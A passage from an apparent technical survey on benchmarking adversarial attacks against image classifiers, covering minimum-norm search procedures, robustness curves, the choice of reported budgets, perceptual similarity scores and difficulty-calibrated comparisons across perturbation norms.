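The search returns 5/255, and the last interval is about 1% of that value. A sweep with the same resolution would take 80 runs. The result is less precise for images that are harder to attack, because doubling uses more of the ten runs. With a threshold of 40/255, the first success comes on the seventh run, at 64/255. The last three runs, at 48/255, 40/255 and 36/255, narrow the threshold to between 36/255 and 40/255.

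This procedure puts PGD at a disadvantage, much as a cut-off does to C&W. A test at a single ε could use all 2,000 queries at that value, but the search uses about 200 at each value, and several of those values are far from the threshold. The disadvantage can't be severe for every fixed-budget attack, since a targeted version of APGD run this way came first in AttackBench's ℓ∞ rankings. The search is also harder to run in batches. After a few runs, different images need different values of ε, and Cinà and colleagues found only one library, AdvLib, whose fixed-budget attacks accept a separate ε for each image.

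The attack's other settings have to change with ε as well. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues drew FGSM's curves with a sweep followed by a binary search, and also used a binary search for the basic iterative method, which is essentially PGD without the random start. When they had full access to the model, each run took 20 steps, and in most experiments the step size was 0.15ε. Those steps cover 3ε at any budget, more than the 2ε needed to cross the ball. With a fixed step of 0.15/255, 20 steps would have covered only 3/255, and the search could never have found an error 5/255 away, however large ε became.

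An attacker can run the same search without access to the model's internals. *HORNET* (Wu, Cinà and colleagues, 2025) runs a fixed-budget attack on the attacker's own source model, then tries the result on a target model, using only the target's predicted label. It doubles ε until the target makes an error, then reduces ε by binary search. Each attempt uses one query to the target. Wu and colleagues chose fixed-budget attacks because minimum-norm attacks stop close to the source model's decision boundary, the surface where its prediction changes, and another model's boundary is often elsewhere. A small distance therefore shows that one model is easy to fool, and the perturbation may be of little use against a different model.

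### Searches built into the attack

Running an attack separately at each ε wastes computation, because each run starts afresh and those at 1/255 and 2/255 do little except rule out small values. C&W avoids a search over ε, but it has to repeat its optimisation for different values of the constant c. Pintor, Roli and colleagues introduced FMN in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*. It adjusts ε after every gradient step, so a single run both searches for an error and shrinks the perturbation.

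FMN works with the margin M, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. The classifier is right while M is positive and wrong once it is negative. The attack starts at the original image with ε = 0. Until it finds its first error, it sets ε by estimating how far away the decision boundary is:

$$\varepsilon = \|\delta\|_p + \frac{M(x+\delta)}{\|\nabla M(x+\delta)\|_q}$$

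The fraction comes from treating the classifier as linear near the current image. In that case, a further change of size s in ℓp can lower the margin by at most s times the gradient's size in the dual norm, ℓq. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual. If the margin is 2 and the absolute gradient values add up to 100, the estimated ℓ∞ distance is 2/100 = 0.02, or about 5/255. The same reasoning justifies FGSM, but here it sets the budget as well as guiding the search.

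The attack then takes a step in the direction that lowers the margin, projects δ back onto the ball of size ε, and clips any invalid pixel values. After the first error, it changes ε by a small fraction γ:

- If the current image fools the classifier, the attack records the perturbation when it is the smallest so far. It then multiplies ε by 1 − γ, and never lets ε exceed the best size found.
- If the current image doesn't fool the classifier, the attack multiplies ε by 1 + γ.

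Suppose γ is 0.05, ε is 6/255, and the attack finds an error whenever ε is at least 5/255. In units of 1/255, ε falls to 5.7, 5.42, 5.14 and then 4.89. The attack fails at 4.89 and raises ε to 5.13. With a fixed γ, it would keep jumping back and forth across the boundary without settling. FMN therefore reduces γ over the K steps of the run:

$$\gamma_k = \gamma_K + \tfrac{1}{2}(\gamma_0 - \gamma_K)\left(1 + \cos\frac{k\pi}{K}\right)$$

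In FMN, Pintor and colleagues start γ at 0.05 or 0.3 and end at 0.0001, so the final adjustments are tiny. The step size for δ shrinks in a similar way. An earlier attack, DDN, also adjusts ε during the run, but it works only in ℓ2 and always rescales δ to exactly the size ε. FMN leaves δ unchanged if it is already inside the ball, which makes the method usable in ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ too.

In untargeted ℓ∞ tests on seven MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, FMN needed between 5 and 22 forward passes on average to come within 10% of the distance it had reached after 1,000. It was much slower in some other settings, and took 631 passes in ℓ1 on one of the MNIST models. (Pintor and colleagues count only forward passes as queries, so their 1,000 queries correspond to about 2,000 in AttackBench.)

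Scionis and colleagues applied the idea to APGD in 2026. Their version, APGD-min, takes its first ε from a linear estimate like FMN's. After a success, it reduces ε towards the size of the best perturbation, and after a failure, it increases ε. These adjustments shrink during the run. It also keeps the step size in proportion to ε. If ε falls from 8/255 to 6/255, the step shrinks by a quarter, so the attack still covers the same share of the ball. At its checkpoints, it halves the step and restarts from the best adversarial example found so far. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞, these are the only changes to APGD.

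One run of APGD-min takes up to 1,000 queries, half of what AttackBench allows for its ten runs of ordinary APGD. There is indirect evidence that it works well. Scionis and colleagues used an automatic procedure to divide 4,000 queries among several minimum-norm attacks according to how much each improved the combined result. In ℓ∞, the procedure gave 3,200 queries to versions of APGD-min and 800 to FMN.

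### From distances to a curve

Once each image has a distance dₓ, drawing the curve takes no further attacks. Its height at each ε is the share of images with dₓ above ε. The curve starts at the classifier's accuracy on clean images, provided images the classifier already gets wrong have a distance of zero. It drops each time ε reaches another image's distance.

Consider an invented test with five images that the classifier initially gets right. In units of 1/255, the smallest successful ε for PGD is 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 on the five images. For FGSM it is 1, 4, 6, 12 and 20. The success rates are:

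| ε (in 1/255) | PGD | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 60% | 20% |
| 5 | 80% | 40% |
| 6 | 80% | 60% |
| 9 | 100% | 60% |
| 12 | 100% | 80% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% |

Testing only at 1/255 or only at 20/255 would suggest that the two attacks are equally good, while testing only at 5/255 would show PGD succeeding twice as often. Each result would be accurate, but only the full set of distances shows that PGD needs a smaller perturbation on four of the five images and an equal one on the fifth.

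A mean over successful attacks alone can still mislead. ART's "empirical robustness" is such a mean, with each perturbation's size divided by the size of its image. Suppose all five images have the same size and the search stops at 10/255. FGSM then succeeds on three images, with an average distance of 3.7/255, while PGD succeeds on all five, with an average of 4/255, so FGSM appears to be the better attack. Pintor and colleagues report medians that count failures as infinite. By their rule, the medians are 3/255 for PGD and 6/255 for FGSM, whether the search stops at 10/255 or continues to 20/255.

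ART also defines success differently, by comparing the classifier's prediction after the attack with its original prediction rather than the true label. An image that the classifier got wrong from the start therefore has a positive distance instead of zero, and pushing it into the correct class counts as a success. Two papers that use different definitions of success could run the same search on the same model and draw different curves, especially near ε = 0.

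The right-hand end of the curve also needs care, because seven doublings from 1/255 bring ε to 128/255, which is just enough to turn any picture into a uniform grey square. Distances that large provide no information about the classifier, but they can greatly raise the mean. If PGD's largest distance in the example were 128 instead of 9, its mean would rise from 4 to 27.8, while its median would stay at 3.

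### Choosing which budgets to report

Papers need tables as well as figures, and a table has room for only a few values of ε from the full curve. The choice of values can change the reader's impression of the attacks. In the five-image example, PGD succeeds three times as often as FGSM at PGD's median of 3/255. At FGSM's median of 6/255, PGD succeeds on 80% of the images and FGSM on 60%. An author promoting PGD would prefer to report the first budget, and one arguing that FGSM is nearly as good would prefer the second.

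A researcher can introduce this bias unintentionally by choosing an ε at which their own attack succeeds about half the time, so that its result is far from both 0% and 100%. Another attack may score close to 0% or 100% at the same ε, which leaves little room for its results to vary. If the researcher's attack is weak, it needs a large ε to succeed half the time, and several stronger attacks may all score near 100% there and look the same.

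A fairer table includes the median of every attack, and budgets low and high enough to show where the curves start to fall and where they flatten out. Budgets of 1, 3, 6, 9 and 20 would be enough for the two invented attacks. With more images, the researcher can use percentiles of the distances. Scionis and colleagues did this when they needed a curve for AutoAttack, which reports robust accuracy at one ε and gives no distances. For each model, they took nine percentiles of the smallest distances their own attacks had found, added the standard reference budget, ran AutoAttack at all ten values and joined the points with straight lines.

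Drawing straight lines between the points introduces a small error. Where the true curve is steep at first and then levels off, the line lies above it and AutoAttack looks slightly weaker than it is, while a curve that bends the other way makes AutoAttack look slightly stronger. Placing the points at percentiles keeps this error small because a similar number of images falls between each pair.

Pintor and colleagues' ImageNet experiment shows how far a useful budget can be from the standard one. They compared FMN with PGD on two undefended models, ResNet18 and VGG16, using an ℓ∞ budget of 0.0004. The standard ImageNet value, 4/255, is about 39 times as large. On ResNet18, PGD succeeded on 51.0% of images and FMN on 55.2%. On VGG16, both succeeded on 49.0%. At 4/255, both attacks would probably have succeeded on almost every image, and the results would have shown no difference between them.

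FMN did at least as well as PGD in all six comparisons, across two models and three norms. The largest gap was in ℓ1 on VGG16, where FMN's success rate was 39.8% and PGD's was 30.4%. This is good evidence that an attack can search for the smallest perturbation without succeeding less often at a fixed ε, although both models were undefended, which is the easy case.

The same experiment shows a problem with very small distances. On the 0–255 scale, 0.0004 is about a tenth of one level. If the original values are whole numbers, saving the attacked image in an 8-bit file rounds every value back to the original and removes the perturbation. Without Carlini and Wagner's rule that a perturbation must survive rounding, an attack can rank higher on ℓ∞ distance by finding perturbations that an 8-bit file cannot store.

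Researchers should choose budgets, like any other setting, on images kept apart from the test set. Otherwise they can pick the point on the finished curves where their attack has its biggest lead, part of which may be chance. Pintor and colleagues tuned the step sizes of both attacks on 20 validation images and tested on a separate 1,000. Twenty images may be enough to find a workable step size, but they give only a rough estimate of a median. If a researcher set ε to the median distance estimated from 20 images, the true success rate at that budget could easily be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. With 1,000 images, it would usually be within about three percentage points of 50%.

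Publishing all the distances makes the choice of ε less important, since any reader can then calculate the success rate at another ε. The ε used for the headline number still needs to be chosen fairly, because many readers will read only that number.

### When a larger budget makes an attack fail

A binary search relies on the assumption that if an attack succeeds at one ε, it also succeeds at every larger ε. An ideal attack has this property. The ball of radius 8/255 contains the ball of radius 5/255, so any adversarial example within the smaller budget is also within the larger one.

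FGSM tries a single point at distance ε rather than searching the whole ball, and increasing ε moves that point further along the same line. The line may enter a region where the classifier is wrong and then return to the correct class. Suppose that, among whole multiples of 1/255, FGSM succeeds only at 3/255 and from 12/255 onwards. ART's sweep in steps of 1/255 stops at 3/255. AttackBench's search fails at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, succeeds at 16/255, and then narrows the interval to reach 12/255. The two searches therefore give different distances for the same attack on the same image.

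The sweep finds the correct smallest distance, but it changes what the success rate at a given budget means. Ordinary FGSM fails on this image at ε = 8/255, while the curve built from distances includes the image as a success because a smaller ε would have worked. The sweep in effect turns FGSM into a stronger attack that tries many points along a line, so a paper should specify whether its success rates are for ordinary FGSM or the swept version.

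Carlini and colleagues warn that an attack is probably flawed if its success rate ever falls as ε grows. A curve built from distances can't show such a fall, because an image that counts as a success at one ε counts at every larger ε. To check for one, the researcher has to test the attack separately at several fixed budgets and plot those results next to the curve.

FGSM can also fail the other check, that an attack with no limit should reach 100% success. In AttackBench, FGSM reached only 97.6% on CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, although the search was free to raise ε. Once ε reaches 1, clipping has pushed every pixel value with a non-zero gradient to 0 or 1, so larger budgets change nothing. FGSM's one fixed direction may never lead to a misclassification, so a failure of this kind doesn't necessarily mean that the code is wrong.

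PGD is less prone to the problem because it can move around inside the ball, but if its step size grows with ε, it may step over a small region of errors that it would have found with a smaller budget. The assumption is also less reliable in searches like HORNET's, where the attack optimises against one model and the search checks success on another. A researcher can test for the problem by running the attack on a sample of images at several budgets above the distance the search returned. If the attack often fails there, a sweep is safer than a binary search.

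### Distances are upper bounds

The distances found by FGSM, PGD and FMN, like those found by C&W, are only upper bounds on the true minimum, so a robustness curve built from them lies on or above the true one.

Not knowing the true minimum perturbation matters less for comparing attacks than for comparing classifiers. If one attack finds an error at 5/255 and another needs 8/255 on the same image and model, the first attack did better there, whatever the true minimum is. But if the same attack returns larger distances on one classifier than on another, either the first classifier is more robust or the attack works badly against it.

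Pintor and colleagues measured median ℓ2 distances on an ordinary MNIST model and on one that Mądry and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ attacks, tuning each attack separately for every image. C&W's medians were 1.49 on the ordinary model and 4.22 on the trained one, which suggests that the training almost tripled ℓ2 robustness. FMN's medians were 1.41 and 1.23, so by its measure the trained model was slightly easier to fool in ℓ2 than the ordinary one. The true median for the trained model can't be larger than 1.23 on those images, so C&W's figure was more than three times the true median.

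The remedy is to run several attacks and keep the smallest distance that any of them finds for each image:

$$d^*(x) = \min_{a \in A} d_a(x)$$

At each ε, the curve built from d* matches the pooled robust accuracy that supporters of a common limit recommend, because an image has d* > ε exactly when no attack has found an error within ε. But the curve needs only one set of runs to cover every budget. Several random starts also help. Carlini and colleagues cite a finding that starting from a random offset can reduce the distance by 10%.

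They also describe a crude search that needs no gradients. The researcher adds large random noise to the original image and, after each success, accepts only smaller perturbations. They suggest a few hundred thousand random samples for each of about a hundred images. Random noise is a poor way to find small perturbations, so a gradient-based attack needs fixing if it misses an error that random noise finds.

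Extra computation can only lower the smallest distance found, so a researcher can sometimes stop early. Scionis and colleagues give an example with two CIFAR-10 defences in ℓ∞. They had evaluated the first with 12,000 queries per image. After 4,000 queries per image on the second, its curve was already below the first one's at every perturbation size. More queries could only have lowered it further, so they stopped and rejected the second defence. This conclusion depends on the first defence's curve being roughly accurate, since a stronger attack could lower that curve too.

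A universal perturbation needs a different search because a single δ has to work on many images. For attacks on single images, the curves can show which attack is stronger at each budget, and some researchers summarize each curve by the area under it. The curves don't measure how visible a perturbation of a given size is, and two perturbations with the same ℓ∞ size can look very different.

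## The case for matching attacks by visibility or difficulty

Two attacks can use the same ε and produce very different images, so some researchers match attacks by something other than a norm. One approach compares attacks at sizes where people notice the changes equally. Another, designed for attacks that share no norm, compares them at sizes that are equally difficult for a well-defended classifier.

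### Where norms and eyesight disagree

Brightening every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 photograph by 0.1 makes the scene look only slightly lighter, but the ℓ2 size of the change is about 5.5, eleven times the standard limit. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) similarly notes that a slight rotation can have a large norm and be almost impossible to notice. Erasing a few important edges can have a small norm and still change what a person sees. *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?* (Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya, 2021) cites Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) for the general point that a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

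Pochimireddy and colleagues also complain that ε has a different role and a different range of values in each method. On ImageNet, they needed an ε of 0.5 for FGSM, 0.03 for ℓ∞ PGD and 5 for ℓ2 PGD to fool the classifier on nearly every image. These values don't show which attack damaged the picture most.

### Scores that estimate visibility

The simplest score in this literature is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which engineers use to rate compressed images. For n pixel values on the 0–1 scale,

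$$\mathrm{PSNR} = -10 \log_{10}\left(\frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{n}\right)$$

in decibels, and higher means closer to the original. FGSM at 8/255 changes almost every value by the same amount, so its PSNR is about 30 on any image. But the formula contains nothing about the picture except its number of values. For images of one size, matching attacks on PSNR is the same as matching them on ℓ2, so PSNR has the same blind spots as that norm.

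The structural similarity index (SSIM) does depend on the picture. It compares small patches of the two images, X and Y, using their means μ, their variances s² and their covariance s_XY:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \left(1 - \frac{(\mu_X-\mu_Y)^2}{\mu_X^2+\mu_Y^2+c_1}\right)\left(1 - \frac{s_X^2+s_Y^2-2s_{XY}}{s_X^2+s_Y^2+c_2}\right)$$

The overall score is the average over patches, and identical images score 1. The first factor falls when brightness changes, and the second falls when contrast or pattern changes. The constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero and are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 on the 0–1 scale. Brightening a patch from a mean of 0.5 to 0.6 lowers its score to 0.98.

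Noise lowers SSIM more in a flat patch than in a busy one. Suppose an attack adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, unrelated to the patch's own pattern. SSIM falls only to about 0.99 in a busy patch with a standard deviation of 0.2, but to 0.5 in a perfectly flat patch. This matches common experience, since grain is easier to see in a clear sky than in foliage. A norm would give both changes the same size.

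A third score, LPIPS, uses a neural network. It feeds both images to a trained classifier such as AlexNet, an early image network, and measures how far apart the network's internal activations are:

$$d(x, x+\delta) = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x+\delta)\|_2$$

Here φ is the list of suitably scaled activations. The hope is that features useful for recognising objects also respond to the changes people notice.

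### Comparing attacks at equal SSIM or PSNR

Pochimireddy and colleagues ran each attack at many values of ε, computed the average SSIM and PSNR of the attacked images, and plotted the fooling rate against those averages. (The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes.) They compared FGSM, a one-step ℓ2 attack, and PGD in both norms with a new attack of their own, which limits SSIM distortion instead of a norm. The fooling rates at matched quality were:

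| Attack | MNIST, SSIM 0.85 | MNIST, PSNR 25 | CIFAR-10, SSIM 0.998 | CIFAR-10, PSNR 57 | ImageNet, SSIM 0.998 | ImageNet, PSNR 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5.6% | 15.9% | 58.9% | 21.0% | 82.7% | 48.2% |
| One-step ℓ2 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 56.8% | 31.0% | 79.0% | 66.4% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 6.6% | 29.8% | 76.1% | 41.6% | 92.3% | 49.4% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 18.9% | 48.7% | 84.7% | 33.8% | 97.6% | 74.5% |
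| SSIM-limited attack | 99.5% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The ranking of the norm-based attacks depends on whether they are matched by SSIM or PSNR. On CIFAR-10, ℓ2 PGD beats ℓ∞ PGD by almost nine points at equal SSIM and loses by almost eight at equal PSNR. On MNIST, ℓ∞ PGD does about as well as the one-step ℓ2 attack at equal PSNR but far worse at equal SSIM. This is probably because the digits have flat backgrounds, where SSIM penalises noise most, and ℓ∞ attacks spread their changes over the whole image.

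The CIFAR-10 result, in which ℓ2 PGD does worse than ℓ∞ PGD at equal PSNR, looks wrong. Equal PSNR means roughly equal ℓ2 size, and ℓ2 PGD can search every perturbation of that size, including those that ℓ∞ PGD finds. Either ℓ2 PGD was run with poor settings or averaging obscured a difference between images.

The matched quality levels for photographs are also extremely high. A PSNR of 57 corresponds to FGSM with an ε of about 0.36/255, less than a twentieth of the standard CIFAR-10 limit. Nobody could see such a change, and saving the image in an 8-bit file would erase it. The photograph columns are therefore an odd test of visibility, because all the attacks they compare are invisible. Only the MNIST columns involve changes that a person might notice.

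The new attack's near-perfect scores should also be discounted somewhat. It stops as soon as the label changes, whereas FGSM always uses its whole budget, so its average quality is higher even without a better choice of direction. An attack designed around SSIM also has an advantage when SSIM is the metric. It scores better on PSNR too, which it doesn't directly limit, but this is only partly independent evidence because its update formula is close to that of the one-step ℓ2 attack.

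Averages cause a further problem. An attack that ruins half the images and barely touches the rest can have the same mean SSIM as one that changes every image moderately. A stricter version would set a quality threshold q for each image:

$$\mathrm{success}(q) = \frac{\text{number of } x \in D \text{ fooled with } \mathrm{SSIM}(x, x+\delta) \ge q}{|D|}$$

Success rate at a given SSIM is like success rate at a given ε, but with SSIM in place of the norm. The comparison can also include C&W, because each of its images has an SSIM even though the attack has no ε.

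### Do people agree with the scores?

Several experiments support the complaint about norms. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), twenty participants saw a source image with up to twenty altered versions and picked the five closest to it. The participants largely agreed with one another, but their choices differed from a ranking by ℓ1 size. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues collected human ratings of how faithful adversarial images were to their originals. They concluded that ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ do not correlate with human judgement, and used the ratings to test fifteen image-quality scores as replacements.

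Alternatives to pixel norms may match human perception no better. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) extended the 2018 study by Sharif and colleagues, which had tested only ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. It reports that no pixel norm fits human perception, and neither do SSIM or distances between a deep network's activations. It also surveyed 32 publications on adversarial attacks and found that 27 used pixel norms, half of them because earlier papers had.

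*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) reports a more hopeful result for LPIPS. Across seven attacks at three sizes each, LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with how noticeable people found the changes. Both findings can be true. If the correlation compares averages for the 21 settings, LPIPS could be unreliable for a single pair of images but still rank whole attacks well, which matters more for matching attacks.

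Unlike a norm, LPIPS is computed by a neural network, so an attacker can use that network's gradients to look for changes that people see easily but that barely affect the score. Two of the seven attacks in the study were designed to stay within an LPIPS limit, so the correlation held with at least some attacks of this kind included. It might still fail under a stronger attack on the scoring network. Researchers who match attacks by perceptual score can reduce this risk by judging them with a score that none of the attacks used, and by showing a sample of the images to people.

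When people judge altered images, the results depend on what they are asked. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) tested attacks that alter colour or texture without a norm limit. In a study with 598 workers, each trial showed an original and an altered image for three seconds, and the worker chose the more realistic one. Workers chose the recoloured images 47.6% of the time and the retextured ones 43.3%, where 50% would mean the altered images looked as realistic as the originals. But a blue car repainted green can look realistic and still be obviously different from the original. Asking about realism suits a threat in which nobody has the original to compare, but the usual definition of an adversarial example is better matched by asking about similarity to the original.

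A looser test is whether people can still name the object. In a 2023 revision of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues had four people label each image and took the majority answer. Accuracy was 95.4% on clean images and averaged 91.2% under eight conspicuous attacks, which overlay snow, wood grain or coloured polygons, for example. One of the eight, Glitch, cut accuracy to 80.2%, and raters marked 16% of its images as corrupted or ambiguous. The results support the view that the other seven attacks preserve the label at the sizes used, but they don't show that all eight are equally visible.

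Visibility can also depend on the victim model. OpenAI's (2019) summary *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* showed the same strong attack on undefended, weakly defended and strongly defended models. The image was more distorted when the defence was stronger, because an attack with a large budget may use only part of it on an easy target. Attacks matched by eye on an undefended model may therefore no longer match on a robust one.

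### Matching by difficulty

Snow, warping and pixel noise have no common norm, and a person may find it hard to rate whether a warped dog is as altered as a snowy one. The original version of the paper that Kaufmann and colleagues revised proposed using classifiers instead of people. In it, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) train models against each attack and measure how well they hold up. The "adversarial training accuracy" of attack A at size ε is the best result any of these models achieves:

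$$\mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon) = \max_{\varepsilon'} \; \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon, M_{A,\varepsilon'})$$

M_{A,ε′} is a model trained against attack A at size ε′, and Acc is its accuracy under attack A at size ε. The two sizes can differ because training at a different size from the test sometimes improves accuracy. If models trained against their respective attacks keep 67% accuracy under one attack and 66% under another, the two attacks are about equally hard to defend against.

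The calibration on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, has these steps:

1. Find the smallest size worth testing. This is the largest ε at which a specially trained model does about as well as an ordinary model on clean images, within 3 points of 87%.
2. Find the largest size. This is the smallest ε that pushes the trained model below 25% or produces images that confuse people.
3. Double ε repeatedly from the smallest size to the largest, and compute the ATA at each value.
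4. Keep the six sizes whose ATAs are closest in total to six reference values from the ℓ∞ attack.

The Gabor attack overlays a striped noise pattern. Step 3 gives ten sizes for it, from 6.25 to 3,200, and step 4 keeps 6.25, 12.5, 25, 400, 800 and 1,600. The table shows the first, fourth and sixth sizes for several attacks, with the ATA in brackets. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 sizes are on the 0–255 scale.

| Attack | Mild | Middle | Hard |
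|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1 (84.6%) | 8 (66.9%) | 32 (12.9%) |
| ℓ2 | 150 (85.0%) | 1,200 (72.6%) | 4,800 (19.9%) |
| Elastic (warping) | 0.25 (85.9%) | 4 (75.6%) | 16 (22.5%) |
| Gabor | 6.25 (84.0%) | 400 (66.2%) | 1,600 (14.6%) |
| Fog | 128 (85.8%) | 2,048 (68.4%) | 8,192 (64.7%) |

The mild sizes of Fog and ℓ∞ match closely in difficulty, and the middle ones match roughly. But quadrupling Fog's size from 2,048 to 8,192 lowers the trained model's accuracy by less than four points, so no Fog size in the chosen range is as difficult as ℓ∞ at 32.

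Kang and colleagues then score a defence against an attack by its accuracy relative to the specially trained models, over all six sizes:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

A score near 100 means that model M resists the attack about as well as a model trained against it. The test needs a wide range of attack sizes because a narrow one can mislead. One model trained against ℓ2 attacks seemed to resist warping at small sizes but failed at large ones.

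Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, extended the idea to nine attacks at twenty sizes each on CIFAR-10. Their ℓ∞ sizes rise to 0.1 in steps of 0.005, and their ℓ2 sizes to 2.5 in steps of 0.125. Their reference for each setting is the average accuracy of three small networks (ResNet-18s) trained against it. They divide at every size separately, then either average the ratios or take the lowest:

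$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}} = 100 \times \operatorname*{mean}_{P} \frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}, \qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}} = 100 \times \min_{P} \frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}$$

P is one attack at one size, h is the model under test, and acc\* is the reference accuracy. The average of these ratios can differ a lot from UAR. Suppose a model scores 60% and 2% at two sizes where the reference models score 80% and 10%. UAR's method gives 69, while the average of the ratios is 47.5 because it counts the hard setting as much as the easy one. Small gains in accuracy also raise a ratio greatly when the reference accuracy is low. In Kang and colleagues' calibration, the reference accuracy for the hardest JPEG attack was 1.1%, so a model at 2.2% would get a ratio of 200 for a gain of only 1.1 percentage points.

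Among 16 defended models, the best average score was 67.76, but the best worst-case score was only 3.30. So every model had some attack and perturbation size at which it kept less than a thirtieth of the reference accuracy. Dai and colleagues argue that an unadjusted worst-case figure would be less informative, because if no model can beat guessing against one attack, every defence looks equally bad.

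### How far difficulty depends on the reference

Kang and colleagues also calibrated attacks on CIFAR-10, where the equivalent sizes differ from those on ImageNet-100. On CIFAR-10, warping at size 2 is about as hard as ℓ∞ at 16, with reference accuracies of 45.4% and 46.5%. On ImageNet-100, warping at size 2 is only about as hard as ℓ∞ at 4, with reference accuracies of 78.1% and 76.2%. Image size probably explains much of this difference, since moving pixels by two places matters more in an image 32 pixels wide than in one 224 wide. But the reference networks also differ, and better training against one attack would change its calibrated sizes even if the images stayed the same.

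Supporters reply that a fixed reference is enough for a consistent comparison, just as a fixed ε is. Kang and colleagues published their sizes and accuracies and recommend using them even for defences with a different architecture. Others can then score a defence against an attack with six test runs and no training of their own. However, the scale becomes outdated as training methods improve.

Weak attacks are a problem for calibration by difficulty. Reference models easily resist an attack that searches badly, so the calibration gives it a larger perturbation size. The measured difficulty can be very wrong. In an example from Kaufmann and colleagues, DINOv2, a large pretrained model, kept 14.4% accuracy on ImageNet under PGD at 8/255, but 0.0% once they used the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack. Their revised benchmark no longer divides by reference accuracies. It fixes three sizes per attack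 and reports plain average accuracy, mainly at the middle size.

### Fixing size or fixing success

However perturbation size is measured, an experimenter who fixes either size or success rate can compare attacks only on the other. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks*, use both approaches for attacks that query a model without access to its gradients. For attacks that use the model's scores, they hold the ℓ2 distance at 3 ± 0.1 and compare success rates. For attacks that use only its labels, they hold the success rate at 99.5 ± 0.5% and compare distances. Most label-only attacks start from a large perturbation that already fools the model and then shrink it, so their success rates, like C&W's, are nearly always close to 100%.

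When attacks are matched by success rate, the chosen rate affects the comparison. Pochimireddy and colleagues chose settings with a fooling rate near 100% on ImageNet, then used local SSIM to measure how much of each image had visibly changed. FGSM distorted 98% of pixels beyond their threshold, ℓ∞ PGD 32%, and the SSIM-limited attack 5%. But at such a high rate, a few images that are hard to fool can make a very large ε necessary for FGSM, which then applies that ε to every image. Matching at a 50% success rate would base the comparison on typical images.

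Difficulty matching also fixes the success rate on the reference models, so it is a poor way to compare FGSM with PGD. At the same ε, twenty-step PGD left the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues about ten percentage points less accurate than FGSM did. An experimenter using that model as the reference would raise FGSM's ε until both attacks reduced accuracy equally. The attacks would then look equally strong, and only PGD's smaller ε would show that it searches better.

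Difficulty matching is more useful when the model under test is not one of the reference models. Kang and colleagues trained a model against ℓ∞ attacks of size 32, and it scored 88.1 against ℓ∞ attacks but 41.9 against ℓ2 attacks. The attack sizes were chosen to be about equally hard for specially trained reference models. The gap therefore suggests that the model learned to resist ℓ∞ perturbations much better than ℓ2 perturbations, since an oversized ℓ2 budget is unlikely to explain it.

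## Can sizes measured in different norms be compared?

Papers that mix norms usually present a C&W attack that minimises ℓ2 length alongside FGSM or PGD with an ℓ∞ limit, as Li and colleagues did when they tested their detector. To compare such attacks, a reader needs to know what ℓ2 length corresponds to an ℓ∞ limit of, say, 8/255. The limit determines only a range of possible ℓ2 lengths, and for images that range is wide.

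### How far apart two norms can be

Suppose the largest single change in δ has magnitude m, so that ‖δ‖∞ = m. The squared ℓ2 length is the sum of d squared changes, where d is the number of values in the image. One of those squares equals m² and none exceeds it, so the sum lies between m² and dm². Taking square roots gives

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

The two sizes are equal when δ changes a single value. They differ most when δ changes every value by the same amount, as FGSM nearly does.

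| Dataset | d | ℓ∞ budget | Largest ℓ2 size within it | Usual ℓ2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet at 224×224 | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.09 | 3.0 |

The usual ℓ2 budgets are smaller than these maximum sizes, but each kind of budget permits perturbations that the other forbids. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single value by 0.5, far more than the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. If the attacker changes values by 8/255 each, the ℓ2 budget allows changes to only 254 of them, about 8% of the image, whereas the ℓ∞ budget allows changes to all 3,072. FGSM is certain to stay within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 only if its ε is at most 2.3/255.

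*Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack* (2024) points out that these norms measure different aspects of a perturbation, even though they are mathematically equivalent. Equivalence means only that each norm is within a constant factor of the other, and here that factor is √d, which is 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet.

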